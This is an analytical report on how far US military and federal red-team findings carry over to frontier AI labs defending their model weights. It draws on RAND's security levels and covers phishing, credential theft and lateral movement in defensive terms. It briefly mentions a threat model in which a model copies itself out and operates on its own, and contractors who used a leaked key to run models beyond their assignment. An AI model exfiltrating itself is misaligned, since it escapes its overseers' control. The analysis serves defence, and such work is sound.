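# Applying the results of military and federal cyber tests to frontier AI developers

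## What government cyber testers do and what AI developers have to protect

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation with its permission, imitating a real adversary. The United States government has sent red teams against its own military and civilian networks for more than two decades, and it publishes part of what they find. Frontier AI developers ("labs" for short) are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers and former officials now urge the labs to defend their models against the same foreign intelligence services that the government's red teams imitate. Those services would most likely try to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The public knows far less about how well the labs' defences hold up under attack than about the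 government's, so it is tempting to apply the government's results to the labs.

### Who tests government networks

Military cyber testing centres on the Pentagon test office, formally the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to Congress each year on tests of weapons and cyber defences. Since fiscal year 2003, at Congress's direction, it has run the Cyber Assessment Program, a series of red-team assessments of military commands and services, mostly during large exercises.

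DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, its chapter on the programme for fiscal year 2023, describes how the work is divided. Red teams certified by the Defense Department carry out the attacks. Assessment teams from the military's test agencies and federally funded research centres plan the event, then analyse and report the results, so the attackers do not grade the result. That year the programme reached four of the armed services and nine combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run American operations in a region, or in a field such as transport). Of the 50 events listed, 15 were assessments during exercises, eight covered network security and related drills, six covered physical security, and most of the rest were special projects on subjects such as aircraft transponders. For difficult targets, including the F-35 fighter and the networks that carry nuclear command, the office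 can call on master-level operators from national laboratories, universities and industry.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs comparable tests on federal civilian agencies and, when asked, on operators of critical infrastructure such as power or water utilities. It publishes some of the results as advisories that don't name the organisation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later reads the test reports, including classified ones, and publishes what it can about patterns across many tests.

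### From permission to report

Before a test starts, the network's owner consents to it and agrees with the testers on the rules of engagement, which are written limits on what the testers may attack, by what means and when. They also agree on who in the organisation will know about the test. The network's own defenders usually do not know, because one purpose of the test is to see whether they notice the attack.

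Next the testers decide which adversaries to imitate and what to attack. A 2023 campaign supported exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command. The commands set the objectives, and the planners used intelligence about real adversaries to pick specific targets. Three red teams worked on the campaign for about six months.

An ordinary exercise gives a red team one or two weeks, which is too short for the patient intrusions that state services carry out. The Pentagon test office therefore also runs persistent operations, which are red-team campaigns that last for months. The testers have time to explore quietly and find ways in that a hurried team would miss. Once inside, they escalate their privileges from an ordinary user's to an administrator's and move from machine to machine until they can cause damage whenever they choose. When the exercise begins, they hand their access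 to the red team that plays the enemy.

The exercise is meant to show how the intrusion affects the mission. Specialists work out the military consequences of a cyber effect, such as a late shipment caused by a corrupted supply database, and the exercise controllers write those consequences into the scenario. Commanders will not allow some attacks on live networks, so the office moves those to closed test ranges, tabletop discussions and wargames.

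Afterwards the testers tell system owners and defenders what they found, and the assessment team writes a report covering the planning, execution, analysis and recommended repairs. A later assessment can check whether the repairs worked. The report is classified. DOT&E's public yearly summary names the commands but describes their weaknesses only in aggregate ("most" commands, "several" commands).

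The Pentagon test office also acknowledges that red teams fall short of the attackers they imitate. Intelligence on the most advanced adversaries is so highly classified that assessment teams often cannot use it in full. The red teams have too few people and too little money, and over several years they lost many of their experienced operators, partly to better pay in the private sector. A successful break-in is therefore fairly solid evidence that the defence can be breached, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it would hold, since the real attacker may be better.

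### What a lab holds, where it sits and who might want it

A lab's secrets include its model weights, the code that trains and runs its models, the training data, the architecture (the structure of a model before training begins), and its researchers' knowledge of which methods work. That knowledge is a target in its own right. The most detailed public study of how to protect these secrets, published in 2024 by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, covers only the weights.

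One is what a thief gets. The weights are the product of all the computing power, data and technical improvements that go into training a leading model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips this expense. He needs only the architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those are 2024 figures and prices have surely changed, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. The thief also runs the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

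The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights, so a lab can give them an interface that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy.

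Keeping the weights in one vault is difficult because the lab has to use them. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: the machines that train it, the research environment where staff adapt it, deployment for the lab's own use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and sometimes the premises of another organisation that runs the model itself. The machines are in data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies, and customers expect the service to answer at any hour, so the lab cannot simply take it offline.

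The most valuable weights may belong to a model that no customer has seen. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model that the company keeps for internal use and rates as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of its strongest models. By contrast, once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no point in guarding any particular copy.

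RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases it cites involve Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

Many people might want a copy of a frontier model. A foreign state could use one in its intelligence or military services, and a rival company could save years of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese labs accused of copying its models. This is better evidence that rivals want the models than that they have stolen them, since a rival can imitate a model by training its own on the public service's answers. Criminals and disgruntled employees might also want a copy. Developers may need to guard against the model itself too, since one of the eight routes to disaster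 in Anthropic's August report is a model that copies itself out and operates on its own.

RAND describes 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software, stolen passwords or a supplier's weak security. Others have little to do with computers, such as bribery, extortion, sending an agent to apply for a job, or an armed break-in. RAND found real-world precedents for the great majority of the 38. Defending very well against one group of methods gives a developer little protection against the others.

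### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

To define "secure" precisely, RAND sorted attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skill behind them. Each tier includes everything the lower tiers can do. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the tier that a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it means in practice |
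|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; careful handling of keys; mandatory outside reviews. Insiders are out of scope |
| SL3 | OC3: major criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; an elite outside red team |
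| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services, which can mount more than 100 a year | Critical safeguards built into hardware, including an outbound limit (a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights); real losses of convenience and speed |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Except in production use, weights on a network with no outside connection; security comes before keeping the service running |

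The requirements increase more sharply at the higher levels. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that a state service knows of undisclosed software flaws that will defeat some of them. At SL4 RAND also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor works on it and was not yet ready for production use in 2024. RAND judged that year that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. It also defines SL5 more cautiously, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers but that one "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

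These levels are based on expert judgement. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. The experts helped to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 methods would be for each tier of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company at SL1. The researchers then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods were judged feasible only for the fourth or fifth tier, and a lab that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

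The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but not at all on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers the measures as a starting point for security teams and says it does not intend them as a compliance standard. No red team had attacked a lab that met the SL3 list to test whether the measures held, so a lab's security level reflects how well protected experts would expect it to be.

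RAND's tiers may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which draws on cases of misuse that the company shut down, argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If that is even partly right, more people can now do what RAND reserved for its upper tiers, and a lab that met RAND's 2024 SL3 list would keep out fewer attackers than RAND expected.

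### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, could not independently verify the report and got no immediate comment from either company. *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, a Greek-language account in Politis, gives the companies' replies to the Financial Times. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more and called the protection of advanced models a matter of national security on which companies and governments must work together. OpenAI called protecting its models a priority and pointed to its several layers of defence, some of which use AI. In the replies Politis reports, neither company disputed the rating.

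Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one critic on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has since looked into how both companies protect themselves. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thought stronger protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow model development.

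Anthropic had conceded much of the point four months earlier, which adds to the otherwise thin evidence of two anonymous sources and a level on a scale of expert opinion. In its August risk report, by Gupta's account, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level, but this deserves less weight because it sees its competitors' defences only from outside. The admission about insiders fits the phrase "just below" fairly well, because RAND puts insiders in the tier that SL3 should stop. However, RAND's example is a disgruntled employee, and Anthropic may have meant a more capable insider.

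The August report runs to 186 pages, covers events up to 15 July 2026 and discusses the security of model weights in an appendix. thezvi, who otherwise found the report more candid than expected, complains that this security is "still stuck at ASL-3". ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own AI Safety Level scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic also plans what it calls "moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers.

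One incident in the same report supports the worry about insiders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They used the models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, for work outside their assignment. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors never obtained the model's weights, and nobody breached the core networks.

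The argument over Anthropic's defences predates these reports. In May 2025 the company put its ASL-3 protections into force with the release of Claude Opus 4, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed preventing the theft of weights as one of their two aims. An outside critic then argued, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that the company was breaking its own policy, which promised robustness against corporate espionage teams. The critic reasoned that Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. Neither side could cite a test, so they argued about contracts and access, and especially about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, against whom Anthropic had promised less.

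The newer evidence has the same gap. The published accounts of the December assessments do not identify the assessors, and none of them reports who attempted an attack, under what rules, for how long, or how far they got. Government red teams have been producing that kind of information since before most of the labs existed. Much of it remains classified, but the released part is probably the largest public record of how organisations fare against skilled, authorised attackers. That record comes from tests of military commands and federal agencies, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a company whose main secret is a few terabytes of model weights.

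## How to judge whether a finding carries over

A finding from a government network carries over to an AI developer when it would hold there for the same reason. Suppose a red team reports that a military command's defenders failed to notice its intrusion for three months. If the defenders had too few people to read their alarms, the finding carries over to a developer that also has too few. If the command's machines were too old to raise alarms, a developer with newer machines can probably set the finding aside, though its defenders may miss an intruder for some other reason.

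The judgement takes six steps.

1. Restate the finding with its conditions: whom the testers attacked, what access they began with, how long they had, and how the public came to hear of the result.
2. Name the cause that produced it.
3. List what that cause requires in order to operate.
4. Check each requirement at the lab. Five differences between labs and government bodies serve as a checklist: labs rent much of their computing from commercial clouds, they change their systems fast, they hold one asset of extreme value, they have no military mission to keep going under attack, and they are private companies.
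5. Look for direct evidence from labs, such as a test, an incident or an admission.
6. Rule that the finding carries over, that it carries over with changes, that it does not carry over, or that nobody can tell yet.

Restating a finding accurately takes care because public summaries leave out details such as the testers' initial access and how long they had. A tester who starts with an ordinary employee's account and gains an administrator's learns about security inside the network but nothing about its perimeter. A team that succeeded in six months might have failed in two weeks.

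Direct evidence from tests of a lab comes late in the process because the earlier steps establish which evidence to look for. A good test of a lab would make the comparison with government unnecessary, but a test of one lab has its own conditions, which need restating. A ruling of "nobody can tell yet" is useful if it is stated with the missing fact, because someone can then find it out. A ruling that a finding does not carry over removes one reason to worry about the lab but doesn't show that the lab is safe.

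### Why the cause matters more than the likeness

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions that must hold for a cause to have its effect. A struck match, for example, starts a fire only where there is oxygen and something dry to burn. The third and fourth steps are a search for support factors. Paul Bartha, a philosopher who studies argument by analogy, similarly argues that someone reasoning from a known case to a new one should first say how the features of the known case are connected with the conclusion, and then ask whether anything in the new case would break that connection.

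A general resemblance between the tested site and an AI lab is not enough to show that a finding carries over. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon test office completed a multiyear assessment of the Air Force's research and development work at one complex and identified weaknesses that exposed data. A research complex is much more like an AI lab than a naval base is, but the public account does not explain what exposed the data, so the resemblance gives no particular reason to expect the same weakness at OpenAI or Google.

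Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They ask when researchers may apply the result of an experiment on one population to another population where they can only observe. In their example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment at every age. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works the same way at a given age in both cities, the answer is

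P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over every age z.

To estimate how likely an outcome would be in New York if everyone there received a treatment, researchers take the effect measured in Los Angeles at each age and weight it by New York's share of people of that age. Suppose the treatment helps 60% of people under 50 and 30% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50 but only 40% of people in New York are, the treatment helps 51% of people in Los Angeles and 42% in New York.

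Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no influence on the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which nobody measured, and the two cities differ in skill. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn the language at a younger age, the result applies as it stands, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The data on skill, treatment and outcome can look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ, which they can't learn by comparing the cities' statistics.

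To record such knowledge, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every point where the two populations might differ. By leaving a point unmarked, they claim that the mechanism there works the same way in both. If every point is marked, the experiment alone supports no conclusions about the second population. In the fourth step, the five differences between labs and government bodies serve as these marks. A difference counts against a finding only if it affects something the cause requires.

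Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing what might go wrong looks prudent, while stating what must be true for a result to transfer invites criticism. Writers on AI developers may be similarly tempted to note that a lab is not a military command and stop there. A condition such as "this finding holds at the lab if a stranger can reach a working network socket" is harder to write but more useful, because a reader can check whether it is met.

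The six steps use this reasoning but lack its guarantees, because the theorems require an experimentally measured effect and an agreed diagram, and a red team's public summary contains neither. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) describes earlier writing on the subject as verbal guidelines for experimenters, and the six steps are also verbal guidelines.

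### An example: testers inside the building

In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon test office ran nine missions using close access teams, which assess the physical security of secure sites and show how someone who gets into a building can go on to attack its networks. Two missions were for the Navy, two for Northern Command, and one each for the Army and for Africa, Indo-Pacific, Transportation and Strategic Commands. The teams found weaknesses at "multiple" facilities that allowed later cyber access and were serious enough to affect military missions. The office then worked with the facilities' owners on the risks and possible remedies.

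DOT&E listed six physical security assessments for fiscal 2023, two at Transportation Command and one each at European, Indo-Pacific and Northern Commands and US Forces Korea, but published no results for them. The finding therefore rests on the nine later missions, and it would be a mistake to count the two years together as fifteen successful tests.

The office leaves out most of the conditions even for the nine. "Multiple" could mean two facilities or many more. The office does not report whether the testers began with a borrowed badge or help from inside, or how long they had. It is also unclear whether they went on to break into the networks or only showed that an attacker could. A careful restatement would be that in fiscal 2025, at more than one American military site, authorised testers found physical weaknesses through which an attacker could reach the network.

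The public account does not include the cause either, but the most likely one is that a person in the building has physical access that a stranger on the internet lacks. A socket in a meeting room may connect straight to the internal network. Someone may have left a computer unlocked. An intruder alone with a machine for a few minutes can attach a device to it and leave. Defences that concentrate on the perimeter do little against someone already inside it, and DOT&E found in fiscal 2023 that many commands were weak behind the perimeter.

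This cause operates only if an outsider can get into the building and find something there that connects to the network. That connection must give him more access than he could get from outside. He and any device he leaves must go unnoticed until he has finished, and a route must lead from that first foothold to whatever he came for.

Getting into a lab's office is probably no harder than getting onto a military base. An office in a city has no fence or armed sentries, and visitors, cleaners and new employees come and go every day. However, a stranger might stand out more on one floor of a small company than on a base with thousands of people. Once inside, an intruder would find plenty of laptops and network sockets.

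How much an intruder gains by connecting to a lab's network from inside the building depends on the network's design. Under a design called zero trust, the system checks users and devices wherever they are, so plugging into a network socket gains an intruder very little. The Pentagon is moving towards this design, but by fiscal 2023 its test office had not yet seen a complete implementation. A young software company may have got further, and its security staff would know whether it has. Even with zero trust, an unlocked laptop is useful to an intruder, because the system treats whoever is using it as its owner.

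A lab may differ most from a military site in the route from an office to the weights. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as reported, their staff laptops should hold no weights, so an intruder at an employee's desk could perhaps use an unreleased model but would struggle to copy it. The intruder could much more easily steal the lab's other secrets, such as source code, experimental results and notes on whiteboards.

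A data centre that a lab rents is probably harder to get into than an office, because fewer people have any reason to enter and the cloud company controls the doors. But the machines inside hold the weights, so an intruder who reaches the right rack is already close to them. A stolen drive may be useless to him if the lab encrypted it, while a running machine has to hold the weights in usable form unless the lab uses confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures.

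The lab cannot settle these questions alone, because another company owns the building and cameras and employs the guards. It would also have to ask them again at each new site it rented. A determined state might find it easier to steal the weights by bribing a technician than by breaking in, and it is unclear from DOT&E's summary whether its testers may simulate bribery.

The direct evidence from labs is thin. Press accounts of the December assessments do not show whether anyone tested physical entry, and the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models had more to do with suppliers than with buildings. The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's admission of weakness against sophisticated insiders. An intruder at an unlocked laptop briefly has roughly an insider's access, but not the insider's knowledge or time, so the admission supports the concern about offices but does not establish it.

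The finding carries over to offices with changes. A lab should assume that a determined visitor could get from the lobby to its internal network until a test shows otherwise, and should expect that he could steal research secrets more easily than weights. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the finding carries over to rented data centres. That depends on how easily a stranger could get in and whether someone at the rack could read the weights, and the lab would need the cloud company's cooperation to find out.

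### How much weight to give government results

A ruling that government tests bear on a lab leaves open how far they should move an estimate once a few tests of labs exist as well. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they have a large old trial and a small new one. One of their answers is the power prior. According to *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, Ibrahim and Chen suggested reducing the influence of the old data by raising its likelihood to a power, a, between 0 and 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. If p is that quantity and D₀ the old data, then

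prior for p, given D₀ and a ∝ (likelihood of D₀)ᵃ × initial prior for p,

where the initial prior expresses what one believed before seeing any data and ∝ means "is proportional to". At a = 1 the old data count in full, and at a = 0 they count for nothing. Values above 1 would give old data more weight than new, which *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, an analysis of two trials by an American cancer research group, rejects as generally making no sense.

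The calculation is easy when each test either succeeds or fails. All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose government red teams got the access they wanted in 8 of 10 tests of some kind. If p is the success rate, the likelihood is p⁸(1 − p)². Raising it to the power a gives p⁸ᵃ(1 − p)²ᵃ, so the ten tests now count as 10a tests. If the initial prior is uniform, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 8a + 1 and 2a + 1. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the general formula. The expected success rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, or (8a + 1)/(10a + 2).

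The expected success rate is 9/12, or 0.75, at a = 1 and 3/4.5, or 0.67, at a = 0.25. If testers then try the same thing twice at labs and succeed once, that adds one to each parameter. The expected rates become 10/14, or 0.71, at a = 1 and 4/6.5, or 0.62, at a = 0.25.

| Power a | 10 government tests count as | Expected success rate before any lab test | After 1 success in 2 lab tests |
|---|---|---|---|
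| 0 | 0 tests | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 tests | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 5 tests | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 tests | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Cutting the weight of the government tests by three-quarters lowers the first estimate by only 0.08, but it raises the standard deviation of the success rate, a measure of how widely the plausible values spread, from 0.12 to 0.20. The first two lab tests slightly widen the gap between the two estimates, from 0.08 to 0.10, so they do not settle the disagreement over a. The gap widens because the labs did better than the government sites and a lower value of a gives the lab results more weight. The choice of a would become unimportant only after many more lab tests. After 10 successes in 20 lab tests, the estimates would be 0.59 and 0.53.

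No formula gives the value of a. The main criticism of the method is that a is hard to choose, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, which concerns patients with COVID-19. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two general reasons for discounting. Statisticians want to stop a very large old data set from overwhelming a small recent one, and they want to allow for differences in how the two studies chose their subjects and ran their tests. A statistician can treat a as unknown, give it a prior and let the data inform it, but the judgement then mostly goes into choosing that prior, and two lab tests contain almost no information about how well labs and commands agree.

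It is more practical to calculate the answer for several values of a and see whether the decision changes. If a lab would pay for a physical test whenever intruders are more likely than not to succeed, every value of a in the table from 0.25 upwards leads to the same decision, so the lab doesn't need to choose among them. The ruling from the six steps can narrow the range. A finding that carries over should have a value nearer 1, and one that nobody can judge yet should have a range that includes 0.

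The power prior suits general doubt about whether a finding carries over, because it assumes that the success rate is similar in both places. When the reader knows of a difference and its direction, it is better to change the estimate itself, as Pearl and Bareinboim do for age. If entering a data centre is clearly harder than entering a naval base, an estimate of 0.67 is still centred too high, even with a wide margin.

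Selection is a separate problem, which Pearl and Bareinboim set aside. Published government cases are not a random sample of government tests, and the tests are not a random sample of government sites. The Pentagon test office does not explain how it picked the nine missions of fiscal 2025, and it mentions facilities where testers found something but does not count those where they found nothing. The Defense Department also made the yearly public summary harder to find by taking down the links to it, which it called "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The files stayed online, and POGO, a watchdog group, posted its own copies.

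In another invented example, testers attack 20 government sites and get into 9, a rate of 45%. The office publishes eight of the successes, because other sites can learn from them, and two of the failures. A reader who counts the published cases finds a success rate of 80%. If the office instead withheld its most alarming successes for security reasons, the published rate could be too low. Lowering a corrects neither error, because it reduces the weight of the ten published cases but leaves the ratio at eight to two. At a = 0.25, the reader would still expect a success rate of 67%, compared with the true rate of 45% at the government sites.

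## Findings on break-in, detection and repair

The Pentagon's public summaries seldom give enough detail to restate a finding with its conditions. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, has published fuller accounts of three of its own tests. One was a 2023 SILENTSHIELD assessment of a large federal agency, a type of test in which the red team gives no notice and imitates a foreign state for months. The other two were of critical infrastructure operators that had asked to be tested. CISA (2023) described the test of a large organisation with sites across the United States (Operator A here), and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) described the test of the other operator (Operator B).

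The operators resemble an AI lab more than a military command does. Their managers weigh security against cost and inconvenience, their staff get email from strangers, and their most sensitive systems sit behind an ordinary office network. Two of the three tests began with phishing, which means tricking someone, usually by email, into running an attacker's program or giving up a password.

| | Federal agency | Operator A | Operator B |
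|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five months of attack, then three of joint work | Three months | About three months |
| Way in | An unpatched web server and, separately, one phished employee | Phished employees at two sites | A back door that an earlier outside tester had apparently left on a web server |
| How far the team got | Full control of the Solaris and Windows networks, and access to a partner organisation | Control of the login system, but neither of two target systems | Control of the login system and some sensitive business systems, but no industrial equipment |
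| When defenders noticed | After CISA told them | Never | After CISA reported the weakness it had used |

At the operators, the red team first tried to stay hidden, then deliberately drew attention to itself to see whether anyone would respond. CISA wrote each account with the organisation it had attacked and presumably publishes the cases that teach other defenders most. Three successes in three published tests are therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. CISA describes a wider sample in the Operator B account, where it writes that in most of its engagements it is not unusual for the red team to gain access to the central login system, and rare to find defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively.

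### What labs and government networks have in common

In fiscal 2021 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged that military cyber concerns "increasingly mirror those in the commercial sector". Its *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for that year attributes this to the military's growing reliance on commercial products and infrastructure. The office cited the SolarWinds attackers as an example. They got into commercial networks, erased the signs of their presence and kept their access for months. If a base and a software company use the same product, a weakness a red team finds in it at the base is probably present at the company too.

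That reasoning covers only findings that come from shared products, but much of what helped CISA's testers was old equipment. Operator B had no monitoring software on one group of legacy machines, and the red team stayed on them unnoticed for the whole test. Operator B had also switched off a default protection on its shared files to suit a few legacy systems, so testers who controlled one server could read the files of hundreds of users. Both operators ran Windows Server 2012 R2, whose default settings let any user look up who the administrators are. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has had long to collect such machines. Google is much older, so outsiders can't assume the same of it.

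Labs also pay well enough to hire some of the experienced operators that military red teams have been losing, but outsiders don't know how many of them work on a lab's defence or how much of the network they watch.

GAO's 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* notes that if the Pentagon makes its newer weapon systems more secure but connects them to older ones, the newer systems are at risk. AI developers face a similar risk because their systems connect to those of suppliers, contractors and cloud companies, some of which have been accumulating equipment for decades.

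### Incidents at the labs

Records of break-ins at labs would be better evidence than any comparison with government, but labs have published details of few incidents. The Meta and Mistral cases that RAND cites show that weights can leak, but a leak does not require a break-in, and outsiders can't learn from either case how long an intruder could remain in a defended lab's systems.

The contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models is closer to a red-team result, because the published account describes how they got in, how long the misuse lasted and how long the response took. However, the contractors began with ordinary working access and never broke into the core networks, so the incident offers some evidence about entry and detection but almost none about how far an intruder could move.

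Anthropic's August admission that its protections would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers is broader but lacks such detail. Both pieces of evidence come from one company, which decided what to publish, and no company's report would include a theft that nobody noticed. Most of the findings below therefore have to rest almost entirely on the government tests and a judgement about causes.

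### Getting in

At Operator A, the testers collected employees' names and worked out their email addresses from the organisation's naming pattern. They wrote to seven people, built rapport with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. The invitation led to a page with a button that downloaded a malicious file, and then a second button appeared that ran it. Two of the seven, at different sites, downloaded and ran the file. The testers then looked up which ordinary users had administrative rights over a useful server and sent them a similar invitation, and one of them fell for it.

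Operator B did better, partly by luck. The testers wrote to 13 people, and one recipient ran two malicious files, but security software blocked both. The operator used two security products, and the testers had discovered only one of them from outside, so they had never tried their files against the other. The software also raised an alert, but no defender read it.

In these opening rounds 3 of 20 people ran the file. They were not typical employees, since CISA chose the targets at Operator B for their likely contact with outsiders. Still, even a much lower rate helps an attacker who can write to many people. If each recipient falls for a message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

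1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each recipient of a phishing message falls for it with probability 0.05, independently of the others. An attacker who writes to 20 people then has a 0.64 probability of fooling at least one. If a lab's staff are five times as careful, so that each falls for it with probability 0.01, an attacker who writes to 100 people succeeds with probability 0.63. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, because someone who recognises the message can warn colleagues. The phishing finding still carries over to labs, because it arises from some people having to deal with strangers to do their jobs, and labs employ recruiters, sales staff and researchers who correspond with people they have never met. How much the attacker gains depends on the other defences in place, as Operator B's second security product showed.

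Attackers can get in through unpatched software when a known flaw stays open on a machine they can reach. The federal agency's web server ran an Oracle program with a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a server behind it, and the agency did not install the patch for three months. Labs use commercial programs with the same kind of flaw. A company that constantly changes its own software is probably used to installing updates quickly, but it may also put new services on the internet more often, and somebody has to keep track of each one. A lab should therefore expect its flaws to stay open for less time than the agency's did, though it may have more of them.

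Password security varied widely among the tested organisations. At the federal agency, the testers found an old backup file containing the scrambled password of a privileged account, and recovered the password by trying a list of common ones. On the agency's Windows network, they found a file of unscrambled passwords that a former employee had left on an open share. Two of the privileged accounts in it had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. At Operator B, the testers tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts (accounts that programs use, not people) but cracked none, because the operator enforced a strong password policy.

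Password strength depended on the operator's own rules, so an operator's sector is a poor guide to it. Commercial cloud customers have the weakness too. Public Now (2024), reposting a security company's news summary, reports Google's finding that weak or missing credentials were the way in for 47.2% of the compromises Google saw among its cloud customers in the first half of 2024. The figure is a share of break-ins, so it doesn't show how many customers had weak passwords. The most common motive was to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests criminals looking for easy victims. Outsiders should assume the weak-password finding applies to a lab until the lab can show that every account, including forgotten ones, requires a strong login. The lab's own staff could check this without hiring a red team.

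### Moving around

In fiscal 2023 DOT&E found that perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands and services it assessed, but that red teams that got past them were "generally successful, at the expense of warfighter missions". A year earlier the office had written that its red teams routinely breach perimeters. Both statements could be true if a perimeter can hold through a two-week exercise but fail over six months. The office thinks a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any perimeter, given enough time. It published no counts in either year, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is real improvement.

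GAO reported a similar pattern in one weapon, which satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people close by. CISA's accounts explain step by step how red teams get from one machine to the next, which the Pentagon's account leaves out.

On a Windows network, servers called domain controllers check logins and hold a scrambled copy of every password. Some other servers have a setting, unconstrained delegation, that makes them keep a copy of the ticket proving the identity of anyone who logs in to them. At both operators, the red team took over a server with this setting, forced a domain controller to connect to it and copied the controller's own ticket. With that ticket, the testers could obtain the administrators' scrambled passwords and pose as almost anyone. Operator A had 52 recently active machines with this setting, and Operator B had 42, excluding its domain controllers.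 At the federal agency, the testers instead waited on a server that administrators passed through and took over a domain administrator's session when he logged in.

The same technique worked at two organisations, which is good support for the test office's view of shared commercial software. It will not work at a lab that has no Windows domain, and a young software company may well have none. The finding can still apply to such a lab, because the technique succeeded where one central system controlled nearly everything else and an intruder could find credentials that led to it. A company can have both of these weaknesses without Windows.

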